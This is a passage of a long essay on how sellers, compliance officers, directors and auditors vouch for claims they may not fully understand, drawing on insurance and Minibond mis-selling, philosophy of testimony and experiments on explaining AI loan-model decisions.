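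Agents had a strong reason to recommend the dominated policy. One sales agreement between a bank and an insurer allowed first-year commissions of up to 35% of the premium on whole life plans and 25% on term plans. At those limits, an agent would earn 8,815 rupees on the endowment policy in the example and 692 rupees on the term policy.

In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent recommended a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had visitors say they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank, but agents still recommended term insurance in only 9% of the trial visits that followed. Across the later experiments, agents recommended dominated products 60% to 90% of the time, depending on what the visitors told them.

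Some of these agents may have believed their own advice. They often argued that a customer who outlived a term policy would have wasted the premiums, which is a common misunderstanding of insurance. But commissions also affected what agents recommended. From July 2010, agents had to disclose their commission on policies linked to the stock market. Anagol and colleagues compared visits just before and just after that date and found that agents became much less likely to recommend those policies. They recommended whole life policies instead, which paid a higher commission that they did not have to disclose. An agent who thought the stock market policy was best for the customer would have had little reason to switch.

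Agents also told customers what they wanted to hear. The researchers varied which policy suited the visitor and which one the visitor initially preferred. Mistaken preferences influenced the recommendation as much as real needs did, even when correcting the customer would have earned the agent more, perhaps because contradicting a customer might lose the sale. Agents gave worse recommendations to customers who seemed to know less about insurance, and better ones to those who said they had already spoken to another agent.

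Other markets show a similar pattern. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research by the economist Mark Egan as part of the evidence that brokers sell dominated structured products, including some complex bonds, to retail investors.

### Different causes, different remedies

If commissions cause bad advice, the obvious remedy is to change how sellers earn money. *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022) reports that Britain banned commissions on retail investments at the end of 2012 and the Netherlands did so in 2014. Its publisher, BETTER FINANCE, is a European investors' group that supports such bans. Disclosure is a milder remedy, but the Indian agents avoided it by recommending a product the rule did not cover. A disclosure rule would probably have to apply to every product an agent can recommend.

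None of this corrects an adviser's sincere mistakes. US government economists estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain, because many advisers would make the same recommendations without a commission. They suggest better education, or screening through professional licenses. With either approach, regulators would have to decide what counts as good advice, and customers might have fewer choices and pay more.

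Without a share of the fee, UBS's advisers still would not have known that the strategy could lose 18%, and an adviser who wanted the fee might have kept recommending it even after seeing the internal chart. A firm that doesn't know whether its sellers are uninformed or motivated by fees needs to address both problems. Changing one thing at a time, as the Indian rule did by accident, can give it some evidence. If recommendations change as soon as the commission does, the sellers were probably not acting on conviction alone.

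The same distinction applies to people who relay explanations of AI systems. The German loan consultants knowingly made up reasons, so teaching them more about the model would not necessarily have made them honest. A compliance officer who has seen only the 92% figure in the loan example may be sincere and mainly need to see the 70% figure.

### Minibonds in Hong Kong

UBS's clients had a combined $2 billion and their own advisers, whereas ordinary bank branches in Hong Kong sold complex products even to pensioners who could not read. By the time the US investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, over 43,700 investors had bought about HK$20.23 billion of its structured products through banks, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council.

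The best-known of these products were Minibonds. A Minibond paid interest like an ordinary bond, but it also depended on the financial health of several named companies. If just one of them defaulted, investors could suffer a loss out of proportion to the number of companies in trouble. Suppose there were seven companies, each with a 1% chance of defaulting in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one default in three years would be 19%, compared with 3% for a bond that depended on one such company. Someone who looked only at the companies' good credit ratings could easily miss this added risk.

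*Distribution of Lehman Brothers-related Minibonds and structured financial products by retail banks*, a chapter of the Hong Kong Legislative Council's inquiry report, gives a mixed picture of what the sales staff knew. The inquiry took evidence from managers, sales staff and customers of six banks. The staff who testified could explain the structure and risks of Minibonds, and one correctly described what would happen if a single company defaulted. However, they testified after the collapse, when the product had been in the news for months, so they may have known less when they were selling it.

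One bank required its staff to pass a quiz before they could sell a new series of Minibonds. The quiz for Series 35 had ten multiple-choice questions on topics such as the length of the investment, the interest payments and the companies' credit ratings, but none about risk. A salesperson could therefore answer every question correctly and be recorded as having passed without knowing how a customer might lose money. The bank said it also assessed staff through role-play.

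Some of the staff misunderstood what the regulator had vouched for. At two banks, the training materials described Minibonds as "authorized by SFC" (the Securities and Futures Commission). The commission had authorized only the registration of the product's documents. It had not approved the product or its sale to any kind of investor. Several witnesses and some of the banks' managers thought that it had reviewed the product, checked the accuracy of the marketing materials or authorized the sale to the public.

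By the time the regulator's narrow claim about paperwork reached a branch, it sounded as though the regulator had vouched that the product was fit for sale. The council's members worried that staff who believed this would be less concerned about the risks and whether the product suited each customer. The banks had also accepted training materials that described the product from the company that coordinated its distribution and wanted them to sell it. One of the six banks did not check the training materials it received from outside.

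The banks' own ratings were no more consistent. One bank rated the risk of a type of Lehman note linked to companies' credit at 2 out of 5, while another rated the same product 4 out of 4. Each bank compared its rating with the customer's tolerance for risk, so a cautious customer might have been able to buy the note at the first bank but not at the second.

Caveats also disappeared inside the banks. One bank's product team wrote in the approval document for Series 27 that the investment did not suit elderly or inexperienced people, or anyone with a low or medium tolerance for risk. The council's members could not find this warning in the approval documents for many of the other series the bank sold. About 15% of the bank's Minibond customers were aged 65 or over. One customer who testified, a housewife over 65 with no formal education, had put nearly half of her available funds into Series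 35.

Bank staff said that they had assessed each customer's tolerance for risk at the point of sale, as the rules required. But most of the customers who testified were unaware of any such assessment, and some recalled that staff had filled in the form without asking them the questions. Customers who had lost money had reason to remember the sale unfavorably, and the inquiry's members did not try to settle individual cases. They did conclude that the banks should not have sold the products to many of these customers.

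### The duty to understand

The law in many places requires sellers to understand an investment before they recommend it, because a seller who doesn't know how a product can lose money can't judge whether it suits a retired customer who lives on savings.

In Hong Kong, the duty applied to both the bank and its staff. Under guidance from May 2007, firms had to understand thoroughly how a product worked, what it was based on, how risky it was and how easily a customer could sell it. Where necessary, they had to question the issuer instead of relying on the prospectus and marketing materials. Separate guidelines required them to train sales staff well enough to understand the products and judge who should buy them. In the United States, the SEC held that some UBS advisers could not form a reasonable belief that their advice was in clients' best interest, because they did not understand the risk.

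Under the duty, regulators need only show that a firm let people recommend something they did not understand and took no reasonable steps to prevent this. They don't have to prove that a seller lied, which is difficult when many sellers are sincere.

There is less evidence that the duty prevents mis-selling. All six Hong Kong banks had procedures for studying products and training staff, but the quality of the work varied greatly. One bank prepared a 41-page analysis of the structured notes it planned to sell, while another listed only one risk to customers for a note that could lose their capital. The supervisors had not found any serious mis-selling before 2008. UBS introduced online training after its 2017 review, with a slide showing that a market fall of 10% to 15% could cost a portfolio 7% to 12%. The losses in 2018 still surprised many advisers, so the training apparently had not reached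 or convinced all of them.

General financial knowledge may not help much either. Most of the Canadian advisers rated their financial knowledge as high, and they still bought expensive funds that performed poorly. After the Minibond losses, the council's members recommended higher academic qualifications for sales staff. These might help staff follow a prospectus, but a salesperson with a degree could still believe that the regulator had approved the product.

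Giving customers specific information before they buy seems more promising. One Hong Kong bank made customers answer 17 questions about Series 35 before they could buy it, and stopped the sale if they answered "no" to any of them. It used similar questionnaires for other products, and a salesperson recalled a customer who decided not to buy a Lehman product after learning from the questions that it did not protect the original investment. This is only one anecdote, from a witness with an interest in defending the bank's procedures.

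None of these cases compares similar sellers with and without a duty to understand, so they can't show how much mis-selling the duty prevents. Regulators and courts also examine failures far more often than ordinary sales. Many salespeople may have studied a product, decided against recommending it and left no record.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An options trade has a short, exact description, which a trained model often lacks. In the invented trade, the result depends only on the level of the index at expiry, so one chart covers every possible case. An adviser who understands the chart knows the largest possible loss.

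The loan model also has a formula, in a sense, because a computer can calculate its decision for any applicant. But if the model uses 20 inputs and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible applicants, and a computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to finish. Nobody can chart all the results. A description short enough for a loan officer has to leave most of them out, and it may be wrong about some of the applicants it leaves out. Simple models, such as a decision tree with a few branches, are an exception.

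A seller's duty to understand a product can't mean quite the same thing for AI. UBS could have shown its advisers the worst case for a trade. A bank can show its loan officers every test result for its loan model, but the model may behave differently with an unusual applicant than it did in the tests.

The contrast is only partial, because the formula for an options trade is incomplete too. It gives the loss at each level of the index but not the chance that the index will reach that level. The YES managers also kept choosing new options, so the formula for one trade could not determine the result for a year. In one respect, the loan model is easier to check than the options strategy, because a bank can rerun the model as often as it likes, while UBS could not create a market crash to test whether the strategy would recover as its managers expected.

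More importantly, the failures at UBS and the Hong Kong banks mostly involved facts that were easy to state. An adviser can understand "this could lose 10% to 20%" without mathematics, and a salesperson could have learned in one sentence that the regulator had not approved Minibonds. The 70% figure in the loan example is just as simple, so a bank that fails to pass it on can't blame the model's complexity.

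Bad explanations of AI may also be harder to notice than bad investments. A YES client could see the 18% loss on an account statement, but an applicant who receives a false reason for a rejection has no similar figure to alert them. In Hong Kong, the complaints came only after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and they reached almost 20,000 by December 2008. A lender could give false reasons for years without any such event prompting its customers to compare what they had been told.

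## Must people understand what they vouch for?

The investment seller's duty to understand a product might seem to apply equally to everyone who vouches for an explanation of an AI system. The argument is simple:

1. Anyone who certifies a claim offers to be its guarantor.
2. A guarantor needs good grounds for the claim.
3. Good grounds require understanding.
4. Therefore, anyone who certifies a claim must understand it.

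The conclusion follows if the premises are true. A parent can guarantee a child's loan without grounds to believe the child will repay it, because the parent is promising to pay, not stating that the child will. But a rejected applicant needs a true reason, so someone who vouches for that reason does need grounds to believe it. If a compliance officer tossed a coin to decide which explanations to approve, some of the approved explanations would be right, but the officer would still have misled readers about how far they could rely on them.

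The weak point is the claim that good grounds require understanding. Almost everyone has good grounds for believing many things they don't understand. The claim is appealing because people who don't understand a piece of evidence often can't tell what it supports. In the loan example, someone who doesn't know what fidelity measures might take 92% agreement as proof that the listed reasons are correct.

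### Trusting people who have the evidence

Many people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read the research. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that such a belief is rational if the person has good reasons to think that experts have good reasons for it. This holds even if the person could never do the research or follow it. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

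Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups examined more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number.

Putting one's name on a paper is a form of vouching, and nobody who signed this one understood every figure. The signers were all experimental physicists, though, and the team met to argue about the analysis before publication. The example is therefore good evidence that people can vouch for work they only partly understand, but weaker evidence that they can vouch for work they don't understand at all.

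Hardwig also points out that trust adds no evidence for the claim itself, and that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the loan example, perhaps nobody has rerun the model to see whether balance volatility weighed most heavily in this rejection. If so, nobody in the chain has the evidence, and the compliance officer's trust in the validator, however reasonable, can't replace the missing test.

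It is less clear who knows the result of a large experiment. According to Hardwig, either individual physicists can know it "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows it. If only the group knows it, a member can say "we know" but not "I know". A compliance officer could then sign on behalf of the bank, whose staff together have the evidence, but could not give a personal guarantee.

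### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks people can pass on knowledge they don't have, though *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) observes that it is natural to think they can't. *Learning from Words*, a review of her book in Philosophy Now, retells her best-known example. Stella, a teacher, believes in creationism because of her faith, but recognizes that the evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks it is her duty to teach what the evidence best supports, so after some research she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the students now know this, although Stella doesn't believe it, because what she tells them is reliable.

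By the same reasoning, a loan officer who privately distrusts a validator's report could still pass on its findings accurately. Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* discusses the objection that Stella's own source knew the truth, so the knowledge may just have passed through her. The objection matters for theories of knowledge, but less for a bank, which needs someone to have done the research on either view.

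The example also shows less about understanding than it may seem to, because Stella probably understands evolution fairly well. She did research and judged which theory had the best evidence. But she does not believe the theory, so although she can report it reliably, she would have to say no if a parent asked whether she would personally vouch for it.

Another of Lackey's examples, from a 2011 essay, is closer to a signer's position. An oncologist is away when a patient's scans arrive, so a competent colleague reads them and tells the oncologist only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. The oncologist then gives it to the patient as her own. Lackey thinks the oncologist knows the diagnosis is correct but should not state it on this basis alone, because patients can expect a specialist to be able to explain her diagnosis. The oncologist could avoid much of the problem by telling the patient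 that a colleague had read the scans.

### Choosing between experts

Anyone who relies on experts has to decide what to do when the experts disagree. Suppose the developer tells the compliance officer that the explanation tool is ready, while the validator thinks it is too unreliable for applicants with short account histories. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

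The officer may be unable to judge the statistics but can see whether the validator answers every objection while the developer leaves the validator's points unanswered. Goldman thinks that pattern would be a reasonable but inconclusive sign that the validator has more expertise. Quick, polished answers are a weaker sign, because a skilled debater can seem better informed than they are.

Evidence of bias is often easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. A compliance officer could likewise ask whether the developer's bonus depends on launching the tool on time.

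Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence for a novice judging experts. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. A novice can therefore test experts' predictions without becoming an expert.

Like outcomes analysis, this method can test the loan model's predictions about approved borrowers but not the explanations of its decisions. The bank would have to build a track record for the explanations deliberately. For instance, it could have the developer and validator predict how the model will respond to changed inputs, then run the model on those inputs to check.

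*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges Goldman's approach, but agrees that novices have little hope of settling such disputes by judging the issue for themselves. Goldman assumes that the novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before deciding. But a bank can train its compliance officer or pay someone else to run the missing test.

### When a second signature adds nothing

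Approval from several people is reassuring, but Goldman uses probability theory to show that it may add nothing. Let H be the claim that an explanation is faithful, X the validator's approval and Y the compliance officer's. The weight of the two approvals together is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first bracket is the weight of the validator's approval, and the second is what the compliance officer's approval adds. If the officer is equally likely to follow the validator whether or not the explanation is faithful, the second bracket equals one and the officer's approval adds nothing.

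In this invented example, the validator approves 80% of faithful explanations and 20% of unfaithful ones. If a reader starts out 50% confident that an explanation is faithful, the validator's approval raises that confidence to 80%.

| What the officer does with explanations the validator approved | Share of faithful ones signed | Share of unfaithful ones signed | Reader's confidence after both approvals |
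|---|---|---|---|
| Signs all of them | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Signs 40% of them at random | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Asks questions that expose some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Runs separate tests as good as the validator's | 80% | 20% | 94% |

The compliance officer can add to the validator's review without repeating it. Goldman allows for a second expert who listens to the first one's reasons, looks for flaws the first one never considered, and agrees only after ruling them out. But the officer can do this only with some understanding of what could be wrong, so a bank that wants the second signature to be a second check needs a signer who can recognize at least some bad approvals.

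Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement from someone who isn't independent can sometimes count as evidence, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower's choice of whom to follow might be informative. If a compliance officer has worked with six validators and routinely accepts the word of only one, that is some evidence that this validator is good. A reader who already knows how reliable the validator is would learn little from the officer's choice.

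### What understanding adds

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy now knows the cause, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down. He also couldn't tell whether the same thing might happen in their next house.

Alison Hills, another philosopher, treats this kind of understanding as a set of abilities. As Hu summarizes her view, they include following someone else's explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusions about similar cases. A related account, which Hu also discusses, requires the ability to answer "what if" questions. For the loan model, these might include "What if this applicant's balance had been steadier?" and "What if the bank began advertising to students?"

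A compliance officer who has only read that the tool passed validation can repeat that correctly but can't answer either question. The question about students matters more for someone who vouches for the tool, because an officer who didn't connect students with short account histories might keep vouching for it after its overall agreement had fallen well below 92%.

Hills doubts that hearing an explanation usually provides such abilities. *Testifying Understanding* quotes her alongside Linda Zagzebski, who thinks even a good teacher can only create conditions in which a student may come to understand. But the paper argues that people can get some understanding directly from what they hear, because some things are easy for almost anyone to understand and others are easy for people with the right background. In its example, a baseball pitcher deliberately lets a strong hitter walk to first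 base because the next batter is weaker. To understand why, a fan who knows the rules would need to hear only which batter was stronger.

This probably applies to many of the facts that intermediaries need. An experienced loan officer who hears that the tool is less reliable for customers with short histories can immediately see which applicants need a second check. Learning how the tool calculates an attribution would take much longer, and one explanation from a colleague would rarely be enough. But the officer can do the job without knowing this.

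Turri proposes in *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation* that an explanation should express understanding, whereas philosophers more often hold that a plain statement should express knowledge. By this standard, a loan officer who knows only what the screen shows could say "the system lists balance volatility as the main reason", but should not explain why the applicant's volatile balance led to the rejection. Turri's evidence is observations of how people talk, which support a social expectation but do not prove a duty. Even so, the loan officer can use the standard to stay honest, by reporting the tool's result as a result and referring further questions to someone who can answer them.

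### Which claims require understanding

To have good grounds for signing, a signer needs to understand the claim and enough of the evidence to see why it supports the claim, but doesn't need to understand how the model works. How much they need to understand depends on which of four claims they are confirming.

| Claim | What the signer needs to understand | What the signer can accept from a well-checked source |
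|---|---|---|
| The document arrived | Which document it is | Everything in it |
| Somebody carried out the stated checks | What the checks were and what records they should have left | The technical reasons for choosing those checks |
| The explanation is faithful | Why the test results support this explanation | The results themselves |
| The system is fit for its use | The use, the system's limits, and which changes would require a new review | The details of specialists' tests |

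A customer who cannot read a letter can still sign to confirm that it arrived. Similarly, someone can confirm that the team compared the imitation with the loan model without knowing why the team chose its measure of agreement, as long as they know what such a comparison is and find it in the records. Both claims are about past events, so they remain true even if the bank later changes the model.

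Vouching for the explanation's faithfulness is different because it requires understanding the evidence. A compliance officer can trust the validator's report that the loan model approved the applicant when the validator entered a steadier balance. But the officer has to understand why this result supports the explanation better than the 92% figure does, and why it still doesn't rule out a larger effect from the short account history. Otherwise, the officer can certify only that the validator considers the explanation faithful.

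Vouching that a model is fit for use requires the broadest understanding, though not the deepest. The signer has to know how the model may fail and what harm those failures could do. Because the approval will cover future applicants, the signer or a named colleague also has to notice when conditions change. Specialists can run the tests, but somebody has to judge whether the results are good enough for this use.

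### Directors who approve accounts

Courts have faced a similar problem with company accounts, which directors approve but other people prepare. The leading Australian case is the Federal Court's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011). It concerned the 2007 accounts of Centro Properties and Centro Retail, two property groups run by the same directors. The Centro Properties annual report classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term, and the Centro Retail report did the same with about A$500 million. The Centro Properties report also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given after the financial year ended.

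The directors had breached their duty of care and diligence, although the judge described them as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody suggested they had been dishonest. They knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees, so a careful reading of the accounts should have led them to question what was missing.

Under the ruling, directors may leave the preparation of accounts to others and do not need "infinite knowledge or ability". But before approving the accounts, each director must read and understand them, consider whether they are consistent with what the director knows about the company, and inquire further if necessary. The directors could not meet this duty by relying on management and the company's other checks.

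The mistakes were not very technical. A current liability is generally one the company must pay within 12 months, and the judge thought the concepts the directors needed were not complicated. So the case doesn't establish that directors must understand everything an accountant does. According to Clayton Utz's *ASIC v Godfrey*, a law firm's note on a later case that applied the same principle, *Healey* left unclear how much financial literacy a director needs.

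For AI, the closest comparison is a manager who approves a validation report containing the 70% figure and knows that the bank is about to lend to many people with short histories, but doesn't connect the two. The manager could make that connection without knowing how the explanation tool works.

### Relying on named experts

US securities law is more specific about what people may leave to experts. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over material falsehoods or omissions in a registration statement, the document, including the prospectus, that a company files before offering securities to the public. Investors can sue the company's directors, everyone who signed the statement, the underwriters, and experts who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of it.

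Everyone except the company can use a defense that depends on who stands behind the part in question. A director who is not the expert concerned must prove the following:

| Part of the registration statement | What the director must prove |
|---|---|
| Not made on an expert's authority | After reasonable investigation, the director had reasonable ground to believe, and did believe, that the statements were true and omitted no material fact |
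| Made on an expert's authority | The director had no reasonable ground to believe, and did not believe, that the statements were untrue or omitted a material fact |

Official statements and documents fall under the same lighter rule as experts' work. Experts must meet the stricter standard for their own parts. Reasonableness means what a prudent person would require when managing their own property.

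Section 11 does not explicitly require anyone to understand the statement, but it is hard to investigate a claim reasonably without understanding it. A director can know much less about a part of the document that an expert has taken responsibility for, but can't ignore a warning sign. If a bank applied the same rule internally, a compliance officer could rely on a named validator's statement that the explanation tool was reliable. After seeing the 70% figure, the officer would have to ask whether that statement was still true for applicants with short histories.

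### Auditors who use specialists

Auditors often need help from specialists such as actuaries or property appraisers, but auditing standards do not let them simply defer to those specialists. Under ISA 620, the international standard on using an auditor's expert, the auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. The auditor must evaluate whether the expert is competent, capable and objective, and must understand the expert's field well enough to decide the nature, scope and objectives of the work and judge whether it is adequate for the audit.

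The auditor then has to consider whether the expert's findings are relevant, reasonable and consistent with the other evidence. If the work used significant assumptions and methods, the auditor must assess whether those are relevant and reasonable too, and if it relied heavily on source data, whether the data are relevant, complete and accurate. An auditor who has done all this and finds the work adequate may accept the expert's conclusions as evidence.

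AS 1210 is the corresponding US standard for specialists whom an auditor hires from outside. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of public companies. The auditor must assess the specialist's knowledge, skill, ability and objectivity, and agree with the specialist on what work the specialist will do. The auditor must then review the specialist's report and evaluate whether the findings are consistent with the work the specialist did, the other evidence, and the auditor's own understanding of the company.

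Neither standard requires auditors to be able to do the specialist's job, but they can't judge whether an assumption is reasonable from the specialist's qualifications alone. If a compliance officer had to treat the validator's work on the loan tool as ISA 620 requires, they would need to ask which applicants the test data included and whether the tool performed equally well for all of them, and an honest answer would include the 70% figure.

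## How can overseers test whether they understand an explanation?

A compliance officer who asks the validator every question in ISA 620 still has to judge whether they understood the answers. Psychologists have found that the feeling that an explanation makes sense, which most people go by, is an unreliable guide, particularly for explanations of how something works.

### Why the feeling of understanding misleads

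In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's mistaken belief that they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study, describes the original procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote out step by step how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

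In an interview with Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*, the psychologist Steven Sloman recalls that people's first ratings of their own understanding averaged around the middle of the scale. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice at once when they can't name a capital city, but a gap in an explanation is much less obvious.

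*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Similarly, a compliance officer who knows what the loan example's table of attributions is for and how to read it could mistakenly think they also know how the tool arrived at −0.9 for balance volatility.

The illusion has held up well. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. The studies also tested whether power makes the illusion worse, which would matter for senior managers who sign approvals. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion. In the first study, though, nearly all the participants were students who imagined either choosing a flatmate or applying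 for a room, so its results may not apply to senior managers.

People who discover that they understand a policy less well than they thought may not change their position on it. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed replications of this finding. One of them, Crawford and Ruscio's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), reports studies with 306, 405 and 343 people. As in the 2013 study, participants felt that they understood the policies less after explaining them, but their positions were as extreme as before. A signer who discovers a gap in their understanding might likewise sign anyway.

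Other people's knowledge can also create a feeling of understanding. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining how any of them worked. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that scientists did not. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale for three of the four experiments:

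| Participants | Scientists understand it | Scientists do not understand it | Scientists understand it but must keep it secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 2.42 | 1.79 | – |
| 106 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 1.77 |
| 257 | 2.10 | 1.90 | – |

The differences are small, and no participants claimed to understand the phenomena well. But they had learned nothing about how the phenomena worked, so any difference came from knowing that somebody else understood them. The effect disappeared when the scientists' knowledge was secret. A compliance officer is in the condition that produces the effect, because the validator works in the same building and can be reached by phone. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, reports the same effect in China, but it is not an independent replication because Sloman was involved in both studies.

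### The same illusion with feature attributions

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to the loan example. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests, with red shading on the details that raised the predicted risk and blue on those that lowered it. SHAP values determined the strength of the shading. Participants could load more requests or invent their own and see what the model predicted.

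A moderator supervised 40 participants by video, and 107 others took part online without supervision. All of them explored the table, wrote an account of how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and then saw their results. Six questions asked for the predicted risk of a new borrower, in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each stage, and the online group also rated it before seeing any SHAP values.

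| Average rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have produced 1.86. Taking the test did not lower participants' ratings of their own understanding, apparently because they thought it had gone reasonably well. The ratings fell only after participants saw their results, and the online group ended up less sure of their understanding than before they saw any explanations.

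Every participant saw the SHAP values before taking the test, so the study can't show whether the values helped. Most participants were laypeople, and the online group spent less than four minutes on average exploring the table. A validator with a week would presumably do better, but would need to take a test and see the score to find out.

### Predicting the model's outputs

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new cases after reading an explanation of it. To measure what the explanation contributes, the tester also needs predictions made without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a typical design. The predictor sees an original question, the model's answer and a new question, then predicts the model's answer to the new question, first without the explanation and then with it.

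Suppose a reviewer at the bank predicts the loan model's decisions on 40 applications without the explanation and gets 24 right (60%). With the explanation, the reviewer gets 30 right out of another 40 equally difficult applications (75%), so the explanation appears to have helped.

If the two sets are independent samples, the standard error of the 15-point gain is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 40 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 40) = 0.103,

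or about 10 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly −5 to +35 points. The explanation may have helped the reviewer a great deal or done slight harm, so the test shows little. With 200 cases in each set and the same percentages, the standard error falls to 4.6 points and the interval runs from about +6 to +24. That is good evidence of some benefit, at least for this reviewer and this kind of application.

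Detecting smaller gains takes far more cases. If the explanation really raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, the bank would need about 740 cases in each set to have a four-in-five chance of an interval that excludes zero. It could pool several reviewers' predictions, but it would then have to account for differences between reviewers.

Using the same 40 cases twice removes some noise, because only the predictions that change matter. Suppose the explanation leads the reviewer to correct eight wrong predictions and change two right ones to wrong, which is again a net gain of six. If each change were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time. The reviewer may also improve just from looking at a case again.

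The choice of cases matters as much as the number. If the loan model rejects 60% of the applicants in the test, a reviewer who always predicts a rejection will score 60% without knowing anything about the model. If one applicant in ten has a short account history, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 20 such applicants. A reviewer who gets 14 of those 20 right probably has a true accuracy between 50% and 90% for this group. The bank already knows that the explanation tool is weakest for these applicants, so it should include many more of them and report reviewers' accuracy on them separately.

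The bank also has to score the predictions against the loan model itself, because a reviewer could learn to predict the explanation tool's imitation of that model very well and still be wrong about the model in 30% of cases with short histories.

A reviewer can predict most of a model's decisions correctly and still misunderstand how it makes them. For example, a reviewer may think the model uses frequent overdrafts when it uses only volatile balances. If the two usually occur together, the reviewer's predictions will reveal the mistake only for an applicant who has one without the other. Good predictions on this year's applicants also don't show that the reviewer would notice when the bank's advertising to students makes the model less reliable.

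### Explaining back, planted errors and disproof

A reviewer can also explain the system back to its developer. Without notes, the reviewer describes what the attribution of −0.9 means and how the model treats a short account history, and the developer asks about applicants who are not in the documents. This exposes gaps that can't be located from a prediction score. Having a listener may matter too. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 19 of the 40 supervised participants lowered their ratings after writing an explanation, compared with 27 of the 107 online, though the supervised group spent longer writing.

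The developer may pass the reviewer too easily, especially if the reviewer repeats the developer's own phrases and the developer fills in whatever is missing. The test also can't detect a mistake they both make. Lahsen found that some climate modelers overlooked shortcomings in their own models, and a reviewer who had learned from them would have passed the test by repeating the same oversight.

Planted errors test whether a reviewer reads critically. A colleague alters some of the explanations, for instance by swapping the values for income and balance volatility, and the reviewer tries to find the altered ones. The colleague should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who flagged every explanation would catch every error. Suppose 10 of 50 explanations contain an error, and the reviewer flags 8 of those 10 but also 16 of the 40 sound ones. The reviewer has caught 80% of the errors,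 but two-thirds of the flags are wrong.

Planted errors can be too obvious to test understanding. If an altered explanation lists a high income as a reason for rejection, anyone with common sense will object, whether or not they understand the model. They might also object to a faithful explanation of a model that behaves strangely. The best planted errors are as plausible as the truth, so a reviewer can catch them only by checking them against test results. Even then, the exercise covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

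Finally, a reviewer can be asked to name an observation that would prove the explanation wrong. For the rejected applicant, the reviewer might answer that balance volatility was not the main reason if replacing the volatile balance with a typical one barely changes the score. The replacement should raise the score by about 0.9 if the inputs affect it independently, but if they interact, the change could be larger or smaller even though the tool calculated the attribution correctly. The reviewer therefore has to say beforehand how small a change would count against the explanation, which is hard to do without some understanding of the method.

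Somebody then has to run the model. If nobody can, as with some vendors' products, the reviewer's answer shows only that they know what evidence is missing. A reviewer may also choose an observation that is very unlikely to occur, which makes the test almost impossible to fail. Even if the test is fair, an explanation that passes it may fail a later one.

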